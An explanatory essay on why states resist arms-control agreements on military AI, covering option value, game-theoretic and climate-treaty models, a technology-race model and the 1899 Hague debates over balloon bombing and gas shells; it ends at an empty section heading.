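# Why states resist AI arms-control agreements: uncertain capabilities and the wish to keep options open

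## What arms control asks of a state, and how rarely states agree to it

Arms control is agreement between potential enemies to limit weapons or their number, testing or use. States have made such agreements for about three centuries, covering warships, poison gas, nuclear missiles, land mines and other weapons. For more than a decade, diplomats have discussed whether to limit some military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) as well. No treaty limits those uses yet, and some governments say no treaty is needed.

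States seldom agree to limit their arms, which seems odd because a shared limit could save both sides money and reduce the risk of war. When two rivals arm against each other, much of what one side buys only cancels what the other bought. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that whatever a state gains over its rival by arming, it could in principle have gained by negotiating, and both sides would have kept the money. They put the cost of the world's militaries at about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2% of world output. An arms race can also make war more likely, for instance when a new weapon gives an advantage to whoever strikes first.

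### What counts as an agreement, and how many there are

The most widely accepted definition of arms control dates from 1961, when the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined it as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, make it less violent if it comes, or cut the cost of preparing for it. *Enemies in Agreement*, by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, starts from that definition. It is broad enough to include a telephone hotline between two capitals, which limits no weapon. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, and states accept them more readily than limits on weapons.

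*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) describes limits that apply at different stages of a weapon's life. Non-proliferation treaties keep states from acquiring the underlying technology. Bans on possession allow states to have the technology but forbid them to develop, make or stockpile the weapon, as with land mines and cluster munitions. Other treaties cap the number of weapons a state may own, as New START did for American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. States can also restrict testing or deployment, as they did when they agreed to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed. Finally, they can restrict how armed forces use a weapon in war without limiting their arsenals.

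How much a state gives up depends on the kind of agreement. A government that has promised only not to use a weapon still has it and can reverse its decision immediately, while one that has given up the weapon may need years to rebuild it.

Most such promises are reciprocal limits, which each side accepts only because the other does too. Before they ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925 against gas warfare, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would stop binding them if another country broke it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) reports this case and a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

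Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, the date of the earliest she could identify, which makes arms control slightly more frequent than war between states. That is fewer than one agreement a year, and the count includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies, such as the Treaty of Versailles. The number of limits freely negotiated between rivals of similar strength must be smaller. But Vaynman counts only written agreements, and states sometimes hold back without one. The United States and the Soviet Union both showed restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War without a formal agreement requiring it. Even with some allowance for tacit cases, Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception rather than the rule.

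### Why a government may refuse

Lamberth and Scharre observe that states unsure of a new technology's benefits and harms tend to preserve the option to use it. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". Uncertainty also makes rules harder to draft, since negotiators who misjudge how a technology will develop write rules that armies cannot follow or can easily evade. But uncertainty can also favour agreement. Behind a "veil of uncertainty", where no party knows whether a rule will help or hurt it, a fair rule may be easier to accept than it will be once the winners are known. Lamberth and Scharre add that a ban can be easier to reach before armed forces have built the weapon into their plans and come to rely on it for defence. Negotiators can also preserve some of a cautious government's freedom through a withdrawal clause, which lets a party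 leave after giving notice, or a review clause, which sets a date or an event for reconsidering the terms.

Other governments think they know what the weapon is worth and expect to be ahead, so they see a limit as halting a competition they are winning. Scharre and Lamberth read the historical record as showing that military value matters more than anything else in whether a state wants a limit. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet most states have renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Coe and Vaynman doubt that confidence is a sufficient explanation, because a state sure of its superiority should still prefer to secure it at lower cost through a treaty that leaves it ahead. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that states do seek such treaties, with stricter limits on the adversary or limits on the weapons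 in which the adversary is strong. But the adversary must also sign, and a rival that expects to catch up has little reason to accept a treaty that keeps it behind.

Distrust is probably the most familiar reason states rarely agree to arms control. A state that holds back while its rival builds in secret may lose more than it would have spent on arming, as Vaynman notes, and development work is often easy to hide. Even a rival that signs intending to comply may be tempted to cheat a few years later, if the weapon has become decisive. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would like fails because one cannot be relied on to keep it once its incentives change. Coe and Vaynman accept that states fear cheating but think this fear explains less than it appears to. A state that wanted to prove its good faith could open its territory to the other side's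 inspectors, so that the agreement would not have to rest on trust.

Inspthe inspections required often prevent an agreement. Monitoring means any way of finding out whether a party keeps to a limit, from spy satellites to inspectors on the ground. An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out, what else is stored there and perhaps how to attack it. Monitoring close enough to prove compliance may therefore expose secrets that help the rival, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. Officials have long recognized this trade-off. In February 1988, as American officials weighed a further treaty with the Soviet Union, Secretary of State George Shultz said they would have to balance the intrusiveness of the inspections they wanted against what the same intrusiveness would do to American security.

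Opposition can also come from inside the country. Maurer describes a long-standing argument that arms manufacturers lobby for confrontational policies to sell weapons, and he notes the reply that these industries may be a response to international rivalry rather than a cause of it. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) finds it hard to imagine an American president negotiating a nuclear agreement without a significant faction in Congress opposing it as not worth the concessions. He expects that a Russian official who favoured talks would face colleagues who would rather save arms control as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. Coe and Vaynman trace much of this domestic opposition to inspection, arguing that hawks can block a treaty because the other side will not accept monitoring strict enough to satisfy them.

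The last reason, which governments often give in the debate on AI, is that existing law already covers the matter. International humanitarian law, the body of law on the conduct of war, forbids indiscriminate attacks whatever the weapon. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI and affirmed, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, that international law applies through all stages of the technology's life cycle. States disagree about whether that law is enough, as Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) record in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The argument has substance, but it does not show that specific limits on AI are unnecessary. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states found it useful to restrict particular weapons even though general law already prohibited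 weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. A rule about lawful attacks also does not cap the number of weapons a rival may build, so it does not address an arms race.

### Working out which reason is the real one

Governments rarely give only one reason for resisting an agreement, and the reasons they give may be the ones that are easiest to defend in public. A state that expects to win an arms race, for example, may say that existing law is sufficient. Technical objections can also reflect a state's interests. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are held under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus. In 2025, delegates debated at length whether a weapon must be able to *identify* targets, as well as select and engage them, to count as autonomous. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require all three functions and warned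 that looser wording could cover guided missiles. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, interpret this seemingly technical dispute as a product of vested interests in which weapons a future agreement would leave out.

A state's willingness to talk is no better a guide to whether it wants an agreement. Maurer argues that states often pursue competitive aims through negotiations in the name of peace. A government that would like a deal may also act indifferent, because its rival could take eagerness as a sign that it will make concessions. Weisiger makes this point about nuclear talks, but he also allows that governments may simply not be interested. Writing in January 2024, he thought leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing saw the harm from having no agreement as too small to worry about, and that nothing like the Cuban Missile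 Crisis had happened to change their minds.

Observers therefore have to infer a state's reason for refusing from its conduct, and each reason predicts different conduct. If a government is mainly worried about inspection, it should sign limits that its rival can check by satellite and reject those that require visits. Coe and Vaynman find roughly this pattern in the Cold War, when most agreements covered arms that each side could watch by its own means. If a government is waiting to see what a technology can do, it should become easier to persuade once the technology has shown it, or should accept an early treaty that is short-term and easy to leave. If it counts on leading, its objections should fade as its lead shrinks. If a president signs a treaty and the legislature then balks, the obstacle was domestic.

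These tests are rough. The leading state usually has the most secrets to protect, so it tends to both hope to win and fear inspectors, and both motives can be sincere. An observer can learn almost nothing about a state's motives from refusal alone, since any of these reasons would lead it to refuse.

### What "military AI" covers

Public debate about AI in war mostly concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. But AI has other military uses. *AI Beyond Weapons* (2023), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists 18 military tasks for AI that come before anyone selects or engages a target. They fall under command and control, information management, logistics and training. For example, software can sift intelligence faster than analysts can, predict when a vehicle will need repair, or build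 a realistic exercise for recruits. AI also supports cyber operations and helps steer drones.

Much of this software supports the use of force without being a weapon itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command systems from defence contractors that assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and commanders across its services relies on AI to interpret incoming information, and one of its priorities is to integrate nuclear command and communications. Contractors have also partnered with AI companies to build military tools on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that summarises intercepted messages for an officer may therefore be closely related to one that drafts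 a lawyer's letters.

AI is an extreme case of a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military applications. Afina and Paoli (2025) stress that a general-purpose technology like AI extends far beyond a "widget". Lamberth and Scharre compare it with electricity, and compare a "no AI" treaty with a nineteenth-century "no industrialisation" treaty. The meaning of "military" also varies between countries. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that some countries' armed forces guard borders, fight organised crime and bring relief after disasters, while others confine theirs to the battlefield, so the same image-recognition program may count as military equipment in one country and police equipment in another.

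A battleship takes up a shipyard while it is being built and looks unlike a cargo ship, so a rival can count it. Coe and Vaynman use warships as their example of a capability that states can limit without inspectors, and cyber weapons as their example of the opposite. Even when two weapons look alike, inspectors can sometimes tell them apart by physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was illegal. They did so by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz, who recount the episode, see no equivalent for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about what a system will do that experts generally would accept as conclusive.

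Negotiators who want something to count have to pick a substitute. Lamberth and Scharre suggest the outward features of a machine that carries AI (such as its size, weight or payload), its observable behaviour, or the computing hardware behind it. For frontier AI, the obvious candidate is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It has the advantage of depending on chips that occupy buildings and draw power. But it doesn't measure how a model is used, so a model that an army uses to pick targets can have the same training compute as one used only in a hospital.

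## What waiting is worth when nobody knows a weapon's value

A government that does not yet know how valuable a weapon will be seems to have a good reason to delay a ban, because it may know more next year. Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, while studying land conservation. Their argument is sound, but it applies only if whoever waits can still choose freely afterwards. A state that delays a treaty cannot count on having that choice, because its rival may no longer want one.

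### The economics of putting off a decision

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the idea in 1974, and so did Claude Henry. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with a tract of land that can be left wild or developed in each of two periods. Nobody knows in the first period what wild or developed land will be worth in the second, but the owner will find out when the second period begins. Because development is permanent, only an owner who has waited can then choose the better use.

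Write B₀ for the later value of the land if it is wild and B₁ for its later value if developed. An owner who waits and learns can expect E[max{B₀, B₁}], the average of the better outcome in each possible future. An owner who fixes the later use today can expect only max{E[B₀], E[B₁]}, the better of the two averages. Option value is the difference between them:

E[max{B₀, B₁}] − max{E[B₀], E[B₁]}

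The difference is never negative, because choosing the best use in each future cannot do worse on average than choosing one use for all of them. Developing early gives up this value, and that loss counts against any irreversible choice made before the facts are known. Fisher admits that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, had ignored it. Early development may still be worthwhile if it brings in enough money.

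Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in a 1994 book. In their example, a firm can build a factory now or wait a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. If it waits and the price falls, it can choose not to build. Pindyck (1990) had observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that with most business investments, firms cannot recover the money but can usually delay spending it. Fisher argues that the two theories are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning to someone who has already waited, which the 1974 theory measures, from the net value of waiting, which Dixit and Pindyck measure. A government deciding whether to sign needs the net value, because waiting during an arms race has serious drawbacks.

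The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Fisher adds that learning and flexibility depend on each other. There is no benefit in waiting if no new information arrives, and new information is useless to someone who can no longer act on it.

This argument works against a ban only if signing is the irreversible step, and often it isn't. Many treaties allow withdrawal, but a state that demonstrates a new weapon cannot make its rivals forget that the weapon works. If building is harder to reverse than signing, option value favours restraint, as it did for the land. Climate economists faced the same difficulty. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, notes that lasting environmental damage is a reason to cut emissions sooner,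 while equipment that firms cannot resell is a reason to cut them later. The wish to keep options open can therefore support either signing or refusing, depending on which options a government means.

### Two states and a ban

In this example, which uses invented figures, states A and B are deciding whether to sign a permanent ban on a new weapon. The ban is worth 0 to each state. If they do not sign, they race while they wait to learn what the weapon can do, and racing subtracts 1 from each state's total. If the weapon turns out to favour one side, that side gains 10 and the other loses 12. If it proves harmful to both, they accept a ban after all and each gets 0. There is a 0.4 chance that the weapon favours A, a 0.3 chance that it favours B, and a 0.3 chance that it harms both.

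Suppose each government assumes it can have a ban whenever it wants one. A expects to gain 10 if it comes out ahead and to fall back on the ban if it does not, so waiting looks worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. For B, the same calculation gives 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Both values are above 0, so both governments refuse to sign.

But both states have overlooked that whichever one is ahead will refuse a ban when the other asks for it. Once each state counts the loss it would suffer from being behind, waiting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.3 × 12 − 1 = −0.6 to A and 0.3 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 − 1 = −2.8 to B, so both would have done better to sign. A landowner who waits can still leave the land wild next year without anyone's permission, but a state that waits can get a ban only if its rival agrees. The state will want a ban most when it is behind, which is when its rival has the least reason to agree.

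The two states could also sign a treaty that either may leave freely. Neither races while the treaty lasts, so both avoid the loss of 1 from racing. If the weapon turns out to favour one side, that side leaves and builds it, but starts late. If the late start halves both its gain and the other side's loss, the treaty is worth 0.2 to A and −0.9 to B, and both do better than they would by waiting. They may still disagree over terms, since B would prefer the permanent ban and A would hold out for the right to leave, but neither has a reason to reject both treaties.

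A confident leader, by contrast, might face a 0.6 chance of being ahead, a 0.1 chance of being behind and a 0.3 chance that the weapon harms both states. Waiting is worth 3.8 to this state even after it counts its possible losses, so it refuses both the exit treaty and the ban.

| | State A | State B | Confident leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being ahead | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance of being behind | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
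| Waiting, if a ban were always available | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Waiting, if the side that is ahead refuses | −0.6 | −2.8 | 3.8 |
| Treaty with free exit | 0.2 | −0.9 | 2.4 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A state's best choice depends on G, the result it expects on average from the contest before the cost of racing. G is 10 times the chance of being ahead minus 12 times the chance of being behind. Waiting is worth G − 1, the exit treaty G/2 and the permanent ban 0. The ban is therefore best if G is below 0, the exit treaty if G is between 0 and 2, and waiting if G is above 2. G is 0.4 for A, −1.8 for B and 4.8 for the confident leader. Two rivals who agree on the odds cannot both have a positive G, because the loser loses more than the winner gains. But if each is confident that it leads, both can have a G above 2, and both then refuse even the exit treaty.

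### Telling uncertainty from expected advantage

The figures make the test suggested earlier more precise for a government that says it is too early to decide. If uncertainty is holding it back, it should accept a short or reviewable limit, such as the five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons that governments agreed to in 1899, but if it expects to lead, it should refuse even that. States do seem to use short terms this way. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, which draws on a random sample of international agreements, reports that states limit a treaty's duration more often when they face more uncertainty.

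The test can mislead, most obviously because a state that fears cheating may also refuse a short limit. Weisiger lists this fear among the things that make a deal's military concessions seem more harmful. In the illustration, suppose A sees one chance in ten that B will sign the exit treaty, build in secret and inflict the full loss of 12. The treaty is then worth 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 12 = −1.02 to A, which is worse than waiting, so A refuses even though it doesn't have high hopes of leading. (B, which has more to fear from an open race, would still sign if it saw the same chance of cheating by A.) An observer can partly separate the motives by looking at what the proposed limit covers, because distrust is a weaker explanation when a state refuses a short limit on something its rival could not easily hide.

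Signing a treaty is also uninformative if its limit would barely slow a state down. If a state lost only a tenth of its eventual gain by leaving late, even the confident leader would value the exit treaty at about 4.3 and sign it.

Large stakes can also lead a state to refuse a short limit. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Someone who believes this will put the gains and losses far above 10 and 12. If they are six times as large, and A's odds and the cost of racing are unchanged, waiting is worth 1.4 to A and the exit treaty only 1.2. A therefore refuses, though it is still almost as likely to end up behind as ahead. A government that refuses a short limit may thus be quite unsure who will win, but still think a small edge is worth keeping when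 the stakes are so large.

### The veil of uncertainty

The veil of uncertainty, by contrast, favours agreement. Kolstad traces the idea to Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan's 1985 argument about constitutions. People who choose a lasting rule do not know what position they will be in when it applies to them, so they tend to favour one they could accept in any position. The political scientist Oran Young applied the argument to environmental treaties in 1994.

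Suppose each of the two states above has a 0.35 chance of being ahead and a 0.35 chance of being behind. Waiting is then worth −1.7 to each, the exit treaty −0.35 and the permanent ban 0. Both states should want the ban now, but the one that comes out ahead will reject it later. This result depends on the loser losing more than the winner gains. If the winner gained much more than the loser lost, two evenly matched states might both prefer to race.

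Other scholars have concluded the opposite about uncertainty. Richard Cooper studied international agreements on public health and concluded in 1989 that countries rarely cooperate when the costs are clear but the benefits are not. For example, governments could not agree on how to control diseases while they disputed what their measures would achieve. Kolstad also describes work by Keisuke Iida, who argued in 1993 that uncertainty about how the world economy works holds back economic cooperation.

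Much of this disagreement comes from studying different kinds of uncertainty. Young wrote about states that do not know which of them will gain from a rule, while Cooper and Iida wrote about states that do not know whether the rule will do any good. With military AI, a government may be unsure both whether it or its rival will build the better autonomous weapons and whether limiting them would make war less likely. The veil argument helps only with the first doubt, and even there it faces a serious counterargument. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that people may stick with the status quo when they cannot tell who will gain from a trade reform, even if the reform would be beneficial overall.

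### What climate-treaty models found

Governments have had this argument over climate policy. In March 2001 President George W. Bush cited the incomplete state of scientific knowledge when he rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. The European Commission's delegation in Washington acknowledged that uncertainties remained but warned that delay could make the damage worse. Economists then used formal models to examine whether countries do better to agree before or after they learn how bad the damage will be.

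Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, use a deliberately simple model. Identical countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to cut emissions, and each outsider decides for itself. Cutting costs a country 1 and spares every country, including itself, some damage. If each cut spares each country 0.3, no country gains by cutting alone, but four members who cut together each avoid damage of 1.2, which is more than the cost of cutting. A fifth member would do better to leave, because the other four would still cut without it, so the treaty settles at four members.

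Suppose there are ten countries and the damage is either 0.15 or 0.45, with equal probability. (These figures are again invented, but the rules are those of the model.) If the countries never learn the true damage, they act on the average of 0.3, and four of them join and cut, which is worth 8 to the ten countries together. If they learn it before deciding whether to join, three join when damage is high and seven when it is low. Average membership rises to five, but the treaty's average value falls to 7 because the large treaty forms when there is least to gain from it. If they learn it after joining but before acting, only three join, they cut only when damage is high, and the average value falls to 5.25.

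Kolstad and Ulph find that learning generally, though not always, lowers the welfare countries can achieve through a treaty. Each country has to live with how the others respond to new information, whereas a single decision-maker could ignore it and be no worse off. In Kolstad's 2003 draft, uncertainty by itself makes the treaty smaller, while learning after countries join but before they act can make it either smaller or larger.

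These results all assume that every country will suffer the same damage, so they have little bearing on the veil, which concerns who wins and who loses. A 1998 model by Na and Shin is more relevant because its three countries start with equal prospects and later have unequal ones. All three join the agreement if they must decide before learning their positions, but at most two join if they decide afterwards. Kolstad and Ulph caution that universal membership in this model depends on having only three countries.

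Finus and Pintassilgo (2009, final version 2013), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*, argue that harmful learning is the exception. Learning has three effects in their account: it helps countries choose better policies, it can change how members and outsiders react to one another, sometimes wastefully, and it shows some countries that they have little to gain from the treaty. Learning does harm only when the last two effects are negative and together outweigh the benefit of better policies. Even then, members can often undo the harm by compensating those who would otherwise leave. With suitable payments, differences between countries can support a larger treaty. Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, also reach a much more favourable view of learning with a richer climate model that includes varied regions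 and payments between them.

Compensation could in principle persuade the confident leader too. With the odds reversed, its rival expects to lose 7.2 by waiting. The rival could offer concessions worth 5 in return for a permanent ban. The leader would then get 5 instead of 3.8, and the rival would get −5 instead of −7.2. But rivals have trouble finding acceptable concessions, since one that strengthens the other side's army defeats much of the purpose. Weisiger points out that American officials would not want to help Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for nuclear arms control.

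These climate results are at best suggestive for weapons. The models concern many countries that share a harm, while an arms race often involves two rivals who each want to be ahead of the other. The models also assume that members do what the treaty requires, which leaves out the fear of cheating. In both cases, though, a bargain that looks fair can fail once states know their positions.

### What a model of technology races adds

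Emery-Xu and colleagues study two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI or a new biological weapon. Each state has a fixed capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety. That effort slows it down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety effort. The winner uses the technology, and the less effort it put into safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that hurts both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the winner avoids a disaster, the loser gets something in between, which is smaller the more hostile the two states are.

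The model depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state with performance k beats a rival with performance k′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m(k − k′))), where m is decisiveness. When m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning. When m is 50, the same lead gives 99%. In most conditions a more decisive race is more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is then more likely to win it.

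Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: neither side knows even its own capability, each side knows only its own, or each side knows both. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. A state that does not know whether it is ahead or behind cannot tell whether recklessness would help it, and it knows that its rival cannot tell either. This resembles the veil of uncertainty, except that the states restrain themselves without a treaty.

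When states are open about their capabilities, they compete less if they discover a wide gap, but cut corners to get ahead if they discover they are evenly matched. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (m). In one set of simulations between very hostile states, openness is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

The atomic bomb is the main historical example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. Secrecy and spending then grew, and the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. This sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in the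 meantime, which would have made its government more secretive and more willing to spend anyway.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show what a state may do when it wrongly believes it is far behind. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was well ahead. The United States responded by building quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. This is one case chosen to illustrate one prediction, so it is weak evidence for the model as a whole.

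The model contains no treaties. Its states cannot stay out of the race, and both know how decisive it is. It covers uncertainty about capabilities and the luck of research, but not doubts about a rival's intentions, which also matter in arms control. It can still help explain when a government might agree to a limit. While progress is hard to predict, an extra year of effort adds little advantage, so a state gives up little by holding back. Once the path to a working weapon is clear, an extra year may decide the contest. Monitoring also becomes more awkward then, because inspectors who confirm that both sides are complying may also show them how close they are to each other, and a decisive race is most dangerous when the two sides are close.

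## The Hague conferences, 1899–1907: aircraft and gas before they were proven

In August 1898 the Russian government proposed an international conference on the growth of armaments. *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* (Hull, 1908) traces the idea to Russian ministers' hope of avoiding the expense of replacing an outdated type of artillery. Russia wanted to stop further increases in armaments and leave the balance of power as it was, without asking anyone to disarm, according to *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* (Hawkins, 1986). Twenty-six countries sent delegates to The Hague in May 1899.

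The delegates could not agree to limit armies, navies or military budgets. The Final Act records only their opinion that restricting military spending was "extremely desirable". But they adopted three declarations against particular weapons. One covered expanding bullets, which Britain already made in India. The other two covered poison-gas shells and bombing from balloons, and the delegates had to decide on these with almost no evidence of what the weapons could do.

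### Balloons and the five-year limit

Earlier attempts at bombing from the air had gone badly. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) recounts that Austrian forces besieging Venice in 1849 launched paper balloons loaded with explosives, and the wind carried some of them back over the Austrians. Even so, several delegates in 1899 wanted to ban the method permanently. A Dutch general thought that dropping gas on troops who could not protect themselves was close to treachery, and a French general feared for civilians. A subcommission voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban.

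Captain William Crozier, the American army's expert, voted with the majority for the ban, but a week later he moved to limit it to five years. He argued that the balloons of 1899 could not be steered and carried little, so their explosives would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike without affecting the battle. An army lost nothing useful by giving them up. But a steerable balloon, he said, might strike at the critical place and moment, decide the battle, shorten the war and spare everyone away from the fighting. Crozier did not claim to know that such a craft would come, but he objected that a permanent ban would settle the matter before anyone could judge it. He added that governments could still extend the ban if balloons turned out no better.

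France and Britain supported Crozier. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia sought a ten-year ban but failed, and the commission then unanimously accepted five years. Holls, an American delegate, explained in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900) that the time limit left states free to act if inventions changed the circumstances. This is a nearly pure case of option value, since states gave up the weapon only for the years in which it was likely to be useless. Crozier's reassurance that the ban could be extended later was weaker. An extension would be easy if balloons stayed inaccurate, because nobody would lose by it, but if they became accurate, the states that owned them would have to agree to give them up.

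Later writers disagree about what Crozier wanted. The Lieber Institute quotes A. Pearce Higgins, a commentator on the conferences, who credited him with a "strenuous attempt" to make the ban permanent, and M. Royse, who thought the American delegation was perhaps the most active opponent of permanence. Hull's and Holls's accounts from the time support Royse, since the only motion they attribute to Crozier is the one for five years. Crozier's first vote may have misled Higgins. That vote also allowed Crozier to ask to reopen the question, which only someone who had voted with the majority could do. Neither account shows whether he planned it that way or changed his mind.

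### Gas and the lone American vote

After failing to get a ban on new explosives, Captain Scheine of the Russian navy proposed a ban on shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Supporters compared gas to poisoning an enemy's drinking water and warned that gas shells fired into a besieged city would kill more civilians than ordinary shells. Every member of the naval subcommission voted for the ban except the American, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, a well-known naval strategist.

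Mahan insisted on having his reasons recorded. He argued that no gas shell was in practical use or had been adequately tested, so delegates would be voting without knowing whether it would be decisive, or whether it would injure men more than was necessary to disable them. He said they could vote intelligently once somebody had produced a working shell. People had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, he noted, and armed forces now used both without scruple. He also saw no logic in sparing men from gas when everyone accepted that a torpedo might sink an ironclad at midnight and drown four or five hundred sailors.

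Andrew White, who led the American delegation, was not convinced by Mahan. In his diary he recorded the reply that torpedoes are used only against military and naval forces, whereas gas could kill vast numbers of women and children in a town. But he felt that a layman could not overrule the experts. The reply answers the comparison to torpedoes but not Mahan's main point, since nobody had tested the weapon.

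British delegates had spoken in favour of the ban, but Britain would vote for it only if every other country did, so its position depended on America's. The chairman, Jonkheer van Karnebeek of the Netherlands, told Mahan that six countries had set this condition and appealed to him to give way. Mahan refused, calling it a "question of principle". In the final vote only Britain joined the United States in opposition, so the other governments had evidently not meant their condition very seriously.

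Britain's naval delegate, Admiral John Fisher, had already argued against limiting new weapons in general. He said that every country wanted the best arms it could get, and that limits would handicap "civilized" peoples in wars against "savage" ones. The British public heard little of this. When a member of Parliament asked in June 1899 what the British delegate had said about bombing from balloons, the minister A. J. Balfour answered, according to Hansard, that the conference had agreed to keep its proceedings secret. Britain accepted the gas declaration in 1907 for the sake of unanimity, which left the United States as the only state outside it.

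### The wording of the two declarations

The balloon declaration, which the ICRC publishes as *Declaration (IV,1)*, banned the parties for five years from launching projectiles or explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". This wording could cover aeroplanes, which did not yet exist. But the ban applied only to bombing, so a party could still design, build and buy aircraft.

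The gas declaration has no time limit. It covers only projectiles whose "sole object" is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). An Austrian delegate pointed out that all explosives give off some harmful gas, and Scheine replied that he did not mean shells that did so incidentally. The word "sole" exempted ordinary artillery shells, but it also allowed a government to argue that a shell combining gas with shrapnel was lawful. The declaration did not cover gas that reached the enemy without a projectile.

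Both declarations applied only in wars between parties, and both stopped applying as soon as a non-party joined either side. For example, if the United States, which was not a party to the gas declaration, joined a war between France and Germany, all the belligerents would be free to use gas. No state had to hold back against an enemy that had promised nothing, but a single non-party could release every party in the war from its promise. Fisher's worry about colonial wars did not apply to gas, because the peoples he had in mind were not parties. A party could leave either declaration after a year's notice. Neither declaration provided for inspectors, but there was little need for them, because troops under attack would usually know that a rule against use had been broken.

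### Uncertainty or advantage in Mahan's vote

The right to leave the treaty weakens Mahan's case. If he objected only to deciding without the facts, the United States could have signed and then given notice once it had them. He could also have proposed a five-year limit, as his colleague did for balloons, but neither Hull nor Holls records that he did. If he never did, uncertainty was probably not his only reason. However, leaving a treaty is more awkward than letting one expire. He complained that people were already attaching "odium" to his position, and a state that publicly renounced a ban on gas could have expected much more.

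The American delegates' instructions suggest a broader motive. The Secretary of State had told them it was by no means clear that the country should restrain "the inventive genius of our people". He also doubted that making wars less destructive would make them rarer, or that states would keep such agreements when tempted to break them in a real conflict. Crozier told the conference that the United States would generally not support limits on military inventions. Mahan also opposed limits on submarine torpedo boats and armour plate, which were much better understood than gas. *Disarmament and Arms Control (1898–1945)* places Mahan and the future president Theodore Roosevelt among the advocates of expansion in the American political dispute over armaments.

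Other great powers were also reluctant to limit weapons that looked useful. When Russia proposed a ban on automatic rifles, which inventors had developed but no army had adopted, nine states voted for it, six voted against, and six abstained. Crozier observed that Russia was the only great power willing to accept limits on improvements that would make its forces more efficient.

Mahan seems to have been protecting his country's freedom to develop future weapons, in a competition where American officials expected their inventors to do well. He was probably not protecting a lead in gas, because nobody had a gas shell. His doubts about gas may have been sincere, but they cannot explain his vote by themselves, because Crozier was just as unsure about balloons and accepted a ban on them.

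### Renewal without the leading air powers

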